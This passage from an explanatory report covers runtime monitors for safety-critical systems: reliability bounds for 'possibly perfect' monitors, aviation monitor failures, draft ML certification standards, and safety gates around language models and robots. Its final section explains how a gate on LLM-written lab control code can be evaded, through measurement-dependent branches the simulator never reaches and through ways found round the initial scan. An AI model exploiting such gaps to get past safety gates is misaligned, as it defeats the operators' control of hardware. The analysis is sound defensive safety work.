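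They start from the reactor protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. It has two channels, and either can shut the reactor down. Channel A is software of about 100,000 lines, too complex for anyone to claim that it has no faults, so its target was to fail on no more than one demand in 1,000. Channel B is hard-wired and very simple. It might have no design faults at all, in which case no design fault could ever make it fail. Littlewood and Rushby call such a channel "possibly perfect" and prove that

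probability that the system fails on a demand ≤ p_A × p_B

Here p_A is the probability that channel A fails on a randomly chosen demand. The other factor, p_B, is the probability that channel B is imperfect, meaning that it would fail on at least one demand. If each is 1 in 1,000, the system fails on at most one demand in a million.

The system cannot fail if B is perfect. For an imperfect B, the proof assumes the worst case, that B fails every time A does. The system then fails only when B is imperfect and A fails on the present demand. Whether B is imperfect is a fixed property of its design, so it is independent of whether A fails on a particular demand, and the two probabilities can be multiplied.

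Multiplying two ordinary failure rates, by contrast, can understate the chance that both channels fail together, because some demands are harder than others. Suppose one demand in 100 is difficult, and each channel fails on a tenth of the difficult demands and on no others. Each channel then fails on one demand in 1,000. If their failures are independent on any given difficult demand, both fail together with probability 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 10,000. That is 100 times the one in a million obtained by multiplying their overall failure rates. If both fail on exactly the same demands, the second channel adds no protection.

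The correct formula for two fallible channels is

failure rate of A × failure rate of B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

where θ measures how likely each kind of program is to fail on a particular demand, and the covariance measures how far the two find the same demands difficult. In the example it is 0.000099, which is nearly the whole answer. Engineers usually have no way to estimate it. The bound for a possibly perfect channel avoids the problem because it already assumes that an imperfect B fails whenever A does.

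An imperfection probability of 1 in 1,000 means that if the same process produced 1,000 monitors, about one would contain a fault that matters, not that the monitor fails once in 1,000 uses. Testing alone can hardly establish such a figure, so it has to come mainly from simplicity and proof. Littlewood and Rushby consider values between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 credible. If the final testing reveals even one failure, the claim of perfection no longer holds and the channel has to be replaced entirely.

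The bound also assumes that both probabilities are known. In practice, an assessor who sees channel A fail may start to wonder whether the developers understood the requirements, and so lose confidence in B as well. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand*, take up this remaining dependence for a channel that is only "quasi-perfect". Littlewood and Rushby deal with it by adding a term *C* for causes that would defeat both channels:

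C + (1 − C) × P_A × P_B

They suggest one in 100,000 as a cautious value for *C*, which is also the limit recommended for such claims in British civil nuclear systems. With one in 1,000 for each of the other factors, the total is 0.000011, or about one in 91,000. Shared causes account for ten-elevenths of this total, so making the monitor ten times less likely to be imperfect would lower it by only 8 per cent.

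An optimiser acts all the time instead of waiting for a demand, so the formula for a monitored controller uses rates. The rate of undetected failures is at most

M₁ + F_A × P_B

where F_A is how often the optimiser breaks a safety rule, P_B is the probability that the monitor is imperfect at detecting this, and M₁ covers failures of anything the two share, such as a sensor. An optimiser that breaks a rule once in 1,000 hours, with a monitor whose imperfection probability is 1 in 1,000, gives one undetected failure in a million hours, plus M₁. That is a very useful improvement, but it is still a thousand times short of the target for catastrophic aircraft failures. The formula also stops at the alarm. The fallback controller still has to save the machine.

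### The price of a false activation

A monitor adds a new danger because it can take over when nothing is wrong. Littlewood and Rushby bound the rate of such takeovers by M₂ + F_B × P_B2, where P_B2 is the probability that the monitor is imperfect in this respect, F_B is how often it then raises false alarms, and M₂ again covers shared parts. A reliable optimiser does not reduce this rate, because the monitor can raise a false alarm even when the optimiser has made no mistake.

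If a false takeover would be serious and engineers know nothing about F_B, they may need an imperfection probability as low as 1 in a million. If tests show that even an imperfect monitor would raise false alarms no more than about once in 1,000 hours, a probability of 1 in 1,000 may be enough. If a false alarm only makes the pilots consult a checklist, the requirement can be looser still.

In May 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, were trying to recover from a series of stalls when a monitor triggered a reset that temporarily blanked their main displays. The monitor treated any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as physically implausible, and therefore as a sign of a faulty data bus, but the aircraft really was rolling that fast. The monitor worked as specified. The fault was in the specification, so proving that the code met it would not have prevented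 the reset.

Efforts to prevent false alarms can cause harm too. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because the tanks that fed them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer that controlled fuel transfer was giving the right commands, but a fault kept them from reaching the pumps. A separate unit could warn of low fuel, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored its warnings unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suggest this was probably to avoid false alarms. They recommend monitoring how fuel is distributed among the tanks, which would have revealed the problem much earlier and seems unlikely to raise false alarms.

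### Machine learning and the aviation authorities

None of these rules was written for neural networks. Since 2019, a joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, has been preparing one that is, designated both ARP6983 and ED-324. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, reports that the first ballot drew about 1,800 comments and that the committee was aiming to publish in June 2026. The working group's current page, EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence*, still lists the document as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026.

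The first issue will cover only networks that learn from labelled examples before they enter service and do not change afterwards, and it will stop at Level C. It therefore leaves out reinforcement learning, the method behind many of the learned controllers described earlier. EUROCAE plans to publish an analysis in June 2027 of what reinforcement learning would require.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has set similar limits. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer of Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, reports that EASA will at first accept no learned components at Level A or B. EASA also will not lower a component's level merely because the component is a small part of a larger system. It is exploring runtime monitors, among other methods, as acceptable evidence.

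The draft standard's limit applies to the learned item, and the older guidelines let a Level C item work under a Level A monitor, so an applicant could try to combine the two to reach Level A. But Bezzecchi and colleagues say that the committee, which includes regulators, has not agreed on initial guidance for Levels A and B, so applicants cannot count on an authority accepting the combination.

The FAA has begun with individual products instead of general rules. Its first test case was a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. Collins chose this function because a mistake would do little harm, which puts it at Level D. The FAA and Collins agreed that the evidence of compliance would be a description of the network and its operating conditions, an account of the training data and process, and test results. The network received no relief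 for being only one part of a larger program. The FAA also worries that the draft standard concentrates on how a network was developed rather than how the finished network performs.

Two 2026 reports for the FAA look further ahead. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* covers three years of work and considers runtime assurance as one way to reduce the risk. It still calls for new standards and certification processes specific to AI, so it does not treat a monitor as a complete answer.

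*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) works through a hypothetical Level A case. After touchdown, the system uses three cameras to keep the aircraft's nose on the runway's centreline. Each camera has its own neural network and an input filter that rejects unusual images. A conventional flight management computer combines the three results and steers. The research is FAA-sponsored but does not represent FAA policy.

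Their safety argument has to show that the specification captures what people actually need, that the system does what the specification requires, and that anything else it does is harmless. In their hazard analysis, the network may give a wrong position if the input filter lets a slightly distorted image through, and it gives no position if the filter blocks the image. Losing all three positions during a landing is rated as catastrophic, as is a wrong combined result, so blocking bad images is safe only while another camera still supplies good ones.

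The team's test results suggest when it might not. A network trained on about 179,000 simulated images from morning, afternoon, overcast and night conditions had a squared error between 2.7 and 3.7 in the three daylight conditions and 15.7 at night. Darkness affects all three cameras at once. This is the difficulty problem Littlewood and Rushby describe, and adding more networks of the same kind would not solve it.

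Military aircraft follow different rules. The US Department of Defense lists its airworthiness criteria in a handbook, MIL-HDBK-516C, and each programme tailors them to its own aircraft. In 2023, Dunlap and colleagues argued for using this handbook to certify a neural network controller with a guardrail around it. This is a proposal by researchers, not a ruling by an airworthiness authority.

### Learned drivers with a separate checker

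Some developers of self-driving cars now describe their software in similar terms. In January 2026, Nvidia presented the system it supplies for a Mercedes-Benz car as two sets of driving software running side by side. A learned model does most of the driving, and a conventional program built on Nvidia's Halos safety system provides guardrails. An evaluator decides which one should control the car. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, wrote in December 2025 that a separate onboard software layer validates the routes its learned planner generates.

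Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, uses three parts called primary, guardian and fallback. The guardian judges whether the primary's decision is valid, and the car follows the fallback if it isn't. The car makes a wrong decision only if at least two of the three parts are wrong. For example, the guardian may approve a bad decision by the primary, or reject a good one when the fallback's alternative is bad. If each part erred once in 1,000 decisions and the errors were independent, the car would err about three times in a million decisions. But heavy rain or an unusual junction could mislead two parts at once, so the figure needs separate evidence that the errors are independent.

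Nvidia and Waymo have disclosed the layout of their systems, but not what share of dangerous plans the checker misses or how often it overrules the planner needlessly. Readers need both figures to judge the layout. It also matters how Nvidia's evaluator chooses between its two programs, because relying on the learned model's own confidence would break the no-bypass rule. Waymo publishes crash statistics, but these measure the whole vehicle and don't isolate the checker's contribution to safety.

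### Robots that run on foundation models

A *foundation model* is a large network trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. Robots increasingly use these models to interpret instructions and plan actions, which creates hazards that no formula describes. A guardrail can keep a robot's arm from hitting a person, but it cannot detect whether handing someone a knife is dangerous or helpful in a given situation.

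*Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes separate protection for each kind of hazard. A monitoring layer assesses risk in the robot's perception, planning and control. A decision gate then screens each plan and sends unsuitable ones back for replanning. An action gate checks the motor commands and corrects any that would break a physical limit. For example, a robot asked to clear a table might plan to put a soft toy on a hot stove. Every movement could be physically safe, in which case only the decision gate could stop the plan.

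They argue that training a model to behave well is not enough, because training creates no barrier between a bad decision and the motors. They also want the guardrails outside the model so engineers can verify and update them separately.

An action gate can offer stronger assurance than a decision gate because it can use the barrier functions and reachability methods described earlier. A decision gate has to judge meaning, and current versions often use another language model, which can be mistaken or manipulated much as the planner can. Kim and colleagues acknowledge these weaknesses in existing methods. Until somebody can verify a decision gate, it is useful as a second check but does not belong in the trusted part of the system.

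### Language models in the laboratory

In 2026, two research teams put safety gates between a language model and laboratory equipment. *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes how a Duke University team let Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 write and run the control programs for an experiment that traps charged atoms, where unchecked code could damage the apparatus.

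Every request from the model needs a token that is valid only for that exact request. A program scans the model's code for forbidden operations, then runs it in a simulator that records every operation the hardware would perform. The program compares each frequency, voltage and pulse with limits that an operator has set for that device. It issues a token if every value is within limits and blocks the request if any value is too high. Code that uses a device without set limits goes to a person, who also has to approve the most sensitive operations. The oven that supplies the atoms has no connection to the model.

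Since the limits are fixed in advance, the model can't get an excessive voltage accepted by resubmitting it. But the simulator follows only one path through the code. It always reports that a light detector has counted zero photons. If a script raised a voltage only after counting some photons, the simulation would never reach that line. The initial scan looks for scripts of this kind but can miss one in which the dependence is disguised. Wang and colleagues therefore limit their claim of automatic protection to scripts whose hardware operations do not depend on measurements.

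The Duke team attacked its own filter with 1,932 test scripts and about 250 further tests. *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (Penkov, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team found ways round the initial scan, and that the filter approved all 631 legitimate calibration scripts in a comparison set. By the reasoning used earlier for flight hours, that result is consistent with a false-rejection rate of up to about 0.5 per cent. The team also kept a separate path round the filter during the first deployment, which the no-bypass rule forbids.

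Penkov and colleagues used a different kind of gate for a machine that coats mirrors with layers a few nanometres thick. Their language model wrote the recipes, and the machine's existing control software enforced the limits. The software checks every command against the fixed set of actions that its access key permits. The interlocks that block dangerous commands from a human operator at the control panel also block them from the model. A separate controller runs the vacuum system, which the model's side can observe but not operate.

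These limits protect the machine but not the product. The first mirror passed every check, but the spacing of its layers was 20 per cent off target. After two rounds of measurement and correction, the error fell to 0.79 per cent. The team did not test the gate against deliberate attacks and left some rules to the operator, including how fast the power may rise.

They also found that the abort command returns at once, but the machine takes about 30 seconds to shut down, and an open dialogue box can stall the shutdown until someone closes it. A program therefore can't treat the command's reply as proof that the machine is in a safe state.
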